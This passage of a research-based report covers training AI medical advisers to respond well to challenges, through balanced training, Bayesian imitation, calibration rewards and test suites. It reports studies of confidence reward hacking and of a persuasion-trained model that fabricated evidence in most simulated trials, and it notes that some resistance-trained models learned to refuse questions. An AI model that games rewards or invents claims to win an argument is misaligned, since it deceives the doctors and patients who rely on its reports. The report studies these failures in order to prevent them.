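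The researchers then compare replies to the same message and train a model to prefer the higher-scoring one. Examples of justified resistance are more common, so the researchers discard some to balance the two kinds.

Tan and colleagues used a simpler method, in which another model wrote ideal replies that rejected misleading arguments and accepted correct ones. The table compares both methods with training for resistance alone. The last column shows how large a share of the challenged answers can be right before the challenges lower the model's accuracy.

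| Model and questions | Training | Retention rate | Correction rate | Challenges help if the share of right answers is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, trivia | None | 55% | 62% | 57% |
| | Resistance only | 51% | 14% | 22% |
| | Balanced | 80% | 69% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | None | 6% | 72% | 43% |
| | Resistance only | 99% | 1% | 65% |
| | Balanced | 86% | 70% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | None | 3% | 99% | 51% |
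| | Resistance only | 93% | 14% | 69% |
| | Balanced | 26% | 89% | 55% |

On trivia, balanced training improved both rates. (These tests used prepared dialogues, so the "first answer" was not always the tested model's own.) Resistance training did not even improve retention on average, partly because in some runs the model learned to refuse questions. When the user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the balanced model's accuracy stayed at 73%, while the original model's fell from 73% to 40%.

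Balanced training helped much less on the knowledge questions, where the model still gave up 74% of its right answers. This is probably because the correct and misleading arguments looked alike, since the same program had written most of them with the same techniques, so the model had to judge them by what it already knew. It had initially answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 72% of the safety questions.

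Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found direct evidence that their smaller trained model worked this way. Using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one, they could predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident the other speaker sounded made no clear difference. Relying on these probabilities is a good way to handle trivia, where a model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce. It would work badly when a doctor reports an earlier scan that the AI has never seen, because the AI's own knowledge can't show what was on it.

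### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Another approach is to train a model on the conclusions a perfect reasoner would draw from the same evidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a simulated travel agent. In each of five rounds, the agent sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the customer wanted. It must work out from these choices how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The simulation allowed 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a simple program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. After five rounds, the program picked the customer's favourite 81% of the time.

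Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 37% and did not improve between the first round and the last. It scored 61% after Qiu and colleagues trained it on conversations in which the agent always recommended the right flight, and 76% after they trained it on the program's recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. Two other small models showed the same pattern, and the skill carried over to hotels and online shopping.

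The program's guesses were probably better training data because they followed from the evidence available at the time. Nobody could have known the right flight in the first round, so a model trained to name it could not learn how. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) found that the model trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program on 84% of choices, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. The first model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%.

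In the clot case, an AI that is 80% sure of a clot and hears "no clot" from an independent colleague who is right 75% of the time should lower its confidence to 57%. A developer could use 57% directly as the training target, but that target is accurate only if the 75% is. The developer could instead train on what each patient turned out to have, which would take about 400 such disputes to estimate the figure to within 5 percentage points. The flight customers always reported their choices truthfully, so these experiments do not show how a trained model would treat a doctor who is sometimes wrong.

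*BASIL* trains a model towards the probabilities that its own earlier estimates imply, so the training needs no outside figures. The researchers tried this on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Before training, attributing a stranger's opinion to the user would have moved the model's estimate from 50% to 76%. After fine-tuning on its most consistent estimates, the same change would have moved it only to 53%. But strangers' opinions, which had barely affected the model before, now moved its estimate from 50% to 66%. The training removed most of the special treatment of users, but partly by making the model more responsive to everyone.

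A model may not need to do the Bayesian arithmetic itself. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they update within a conversation, but concluded that they could already make complex updates with suitable tools. An AI adviser could estimate how reliable a colleague is and use a calculator for the multiplication.

### Rewarding honest confidence

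In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and used the reward

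reward = *r* − (*q* − *r*)²

where *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. The second term is a Brier score, half the size of the one used in the forecasting tournament.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. The average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the probability that it is right.

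A logarithmic penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, lacks this property. It also favours honest confidence in any one answer, but combined with the same reward for being right, it can score a deliberately wrong answer above an honest attempt. An answer with a 57% chance of being right, stated with 57% confidence, would score 0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would score 0. Some developers limit the size of the logarithmic penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models can exploit badly designed combinations in practice, which it calls confidence reward hacking.

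Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, after removing some of the information needed to answer many of them. With the usual reward, the model's stated confidence was off by an average of 37 percentage points. With the new reward, the error was 3 points, and accuracy was almost the same (62% compared with 63%). On six other sets of questions, the error fell from 46 points to 21, a large improvement that still left the model badly calibrated.

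### What the model learns from its challengers

Those questions involved no challenges, but a developer could apply the same penalty to an adviser's confidence after one. Suppose the first answer was right in 57% of the challenged training cases, and nothing in the conversations distinguishes those cases from the rest. If the adviser always states confidence *q* in its first answer after a challenge, its average penalty is

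0.57(1 − *q*)² + 0.43*q*² = 0.245 + (*q* − 0.57)²

The average penalty under the Brier score is lowest when the adviser states 57%. An adviser that stayed at 80% would average 0.298, and one that dropped to 20% would average 0.382. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the general result that stating the true probability always minimises the average Brier score.

The chance that a challenged answer is right may be very different in the training data than in a hospital. If every challenger in the training data is wrong, the adviser learns to meet every objection with complete certainty, and if every challenger is right, it learns to have no confidence in any disputed answer. The adviser is useless in both cases, even though the score works correctly.

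Even balanced training data can teach an adviser the wrong level of confidence. Suppose a developer makes half of the first answers right and half wrong, and an independent colleague who is right 75% of the time challenges them. When the colleague disagrees, the first answer is right in only 25% of cases, so the adviser learns to report 25% confidence. In a hospital where 80% of the adviser's first answers are right, it should report 57% after the same disagreement. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the adviser's odds by the ratio of the new starting odds to the old. Here the starting odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so the adviser's odds of 1:3 become 4:3, or 57%. *BASIL* makes the same adjustment when it corrects a model's starting estimate.

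If the conversations contain clues, an adviser that uses them will get a better Brier score. Suppose half of the challenges include a new test result, and the first answer is right 30% of the time in those cases. The other half include no new evidence, and the first answer is right 84% of the time. An adviser that always gives its first answer a 57% chance of being right has an average Brier penalty of 0.245. The penalty falls to 0.172 if the adviser says 30% when there is a new test result and 84% when there isn't.

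### What the training data must vary

An adviser can learn to use a clue only if the clue varies in its training data. It can also learn a bad shortcut if two things always occur together.

| What should vary | What the adviser may learn if it does not |
|---|---|
| Whether the first answer is right | To keep every disputed answer, or to drop every one |
| How reliable the challenger is | To give an expert and a guesser the same weight |
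| Whether the challenge contains a new fact, and whether the fact is true | To accept anything that looks like evidence |
| Who speaks first, and who has seen whose answer | To treat a copied opinion as an independent one |

Ma and colleagues' joint training could teach a model a shortcut. In their examples, pressure always followed a right answer, and a reference note always followed a wrong one and was always accurate. A model could do well by learning to ignore "Are you sure?" and accept any reference note, without weighing the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test false or conflicting evidence. An adviser also needs examples in which the laboratory result belongs to another patient, and examples in which a doctor who gives no reason turns out to be right.

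Arguments that sound well supported need the same treatment. Tan and colleagues compared simply repeating an answer with giving arguments that cited data or facts. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the added evidence raised the share of errors the models corrected from 78% to 86%, but also raised the share of right answers they gave up from 32% to 41%.

A model can learn to weigh a challenger's reliability only if the training conversations contain a sign of it, such as a verified role or a record of past disputes, and challengers are right as often as that sign implies. Challenges that offer no argument or evidence should follow both right and wrong answers at realistic rates. The data should also include conversations in which nobody objects, since the lack of an objection is mild evidence that the answer was right.

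In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' debates between Llama-3.1-70B and the weaker 8B version, the pair's final accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model answered first. Both models gave their first answers independently, but whichever answered first was also the first to read the other's argument, and often accepted it. Balanced training removed most of this difference. A medical adviser should practise answering before the doctor, answering after the doctor, and responding to a doctor who has already read the adviser's report.

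### Learning from real disputes

Artificial conversations can vary all of these things, but the simulated challengers may not argue or make mistakes the way doctors do. Hospitals could supply real examples from second opinions and overrides. A useful record would contain the AI's first answer and confidence, the doctor's exact words, whether the doctor had already seen the AI's answer, and a later verdict on who was right.

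The weak point is the judgment of who was right. If a hospital treats the doctor's final decision as the right answer, every override in its data counts as correct, and the AI learns to change its answer whenever a doctor disagrees. The same problem arises when a second opinion is used as the standard for judging the first. Overrides that concern treatment rather than diagnosis should not count as AI errors.

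Random errors in the labels pull an adviser's confidence towards 50%. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, an adviser learns to give a probability of 86% when it should give 95%, and 56% when it should give 57%. Most of its answers stay the same, but it becomes too hesitant when it has good reason to be confident.

Label errors that run in one direction can teach an AI the wrong response to a dispute. Suppose an AI that has reported clots is right in 57% of disputes, but the reference standard misses a fifth of the real clots. The AI will then appear to be right in only 46% of disputes, and it will learn to give in when it should not. A hospital can partly correct for this by carefully reviewing a sample of the labels to estimate how often they are wrong, and in which direction.

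Real records are also scarce. The study of eardrum photographs, for example, recorded only 104 rejections of the AI's answer, far too few to train a model on directly. Developers would do better to use such records to estimate how often each group of doctors is right and what kinds of reasons they give, and then generate artificial conversations that match those estimates. They would have to update the estimates, because doctors' behaviour changes as they get used to an AI. They should also keep some real disputes out of training to test the model on.

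### Rewards for changing someone's mind

A developer might also want an adviser that can persuade a doctor when the adviser is right. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied the effects of rewarding a model for persuasion itself. They used records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. One model acted as prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and another acted as a juror. After each of three exchanges, the juror stated the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

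The small model Qwen3-4B raised a stubborn juror's probability estimate, which started at 10%, by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. It invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after. The trained model used false information in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with the stubborn one. This behavior also spread to simulated conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which were not part of its training.

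Logical arguments, like fabrications, were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish between the two. Some of the fabrication was not deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial.

Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions about acceptable methods, a few examples of honest persuasion, and penalties for dishonest methods. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

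An AI rewarded whenever a radiologist withdrew an objection would have the same incentive to invent a finding. The incentive would be strongest with the doctors who were hardest to convince, including those who were right. Persuasion-balanced training carries a milder version of this risk because it scores a reply on whether it leads to right answers, not on whether its argument is true. It would be safer to score the adviser on its own answer and confidence, and to penalise any claim the patient's record does not support.

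### A test suite

A test of an adviser should record its answer and confidence before any challenge. From that point, testers can run the same case several times with a different message each time, so that differences in the result come from the message and not the case. One message should be a neutral question, to show how often the adviser changes its mind without being challenged.

The results need a separate line for each type of challenge, because an average can hide opposite faults. Here is how a developer might read them for one adviser. (The figures are invented.)

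| Challenge | Retention rate | Correction rate | What the rates suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 96% | 5% | The adviser seldom changes its answer, which is reasonable |
| An unverified title and a different answer | 55% | 50% | It gives way about as often when it is right as when it is wrong |
| An argument it can check against the scan | 85% | 30% | It resists bad arguments but misses most good ones |
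| A new test result, sometimes from another patient | 60% | 95% | It accepts results without checking whose they are |

Measuring the correction rate takes many cases if the adviser is rarely wrong. With 100 wrong first answers, a measured correction rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. An adviser that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 2,000 questions to produce that many errors. Testers can save time by planting a wrong first answer in the conversation, but the adviser may be more likely to change a planted answer than one it reached itself.

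The suite should also attribute the same opinion to the user in some cases and to a third party in others, as *BASIL* does, to test whether the adviser favours the user. It should count claims that have no basis in the patient's record and measure accuracy before any challenge, since resistance training lowered that accuracy in some models.

To test calibration after a challenge, testers group the adviser's answers by stated confidence and check what share of each group was right. They have to do this separately for each type of challenge, because an adviser that says 57% after every challenge can look perfectly calibrated overall even if its answers are right 30% of the time after a test result and 84% of the time after a bare challenge. The Brier score would also reveal this problem, because it penalises an adviser for giving both cases the same confidence.

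Testing calibration requires a different set of cases from measuring correction and retention rates. Those rates are easiest to measure when about half of the adviser's first answers are wrong, but an adviser that is well calibrated for a hospital will look overconfident on such a set. Testers should therefore check its confidence on a set where each kind of case and challenge is about as common as it is in practice.

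The movement test should also be run on this realistic set, since it compares changes in confidence with the fall in uncertainty over whole conversations. It can reveal a fault that correction and retention rates don't show. Suppose an adviser drops from 80% to 60% whenever a doctor asks "Are you sure?", then returns to 80% when the doctor accepts its reply. It never changes its answer, so its retention rate is perfect. But each conversation adds 0.08 of movement and removes no uncertainty, and about 40 such conversations would be enough for Augenblick and Rabin's main statistical test. If a developer stopped the swings by training the adviser to ignore doctors altogether, the adviser could pass the movement test, but its correction rate would fall to zero.
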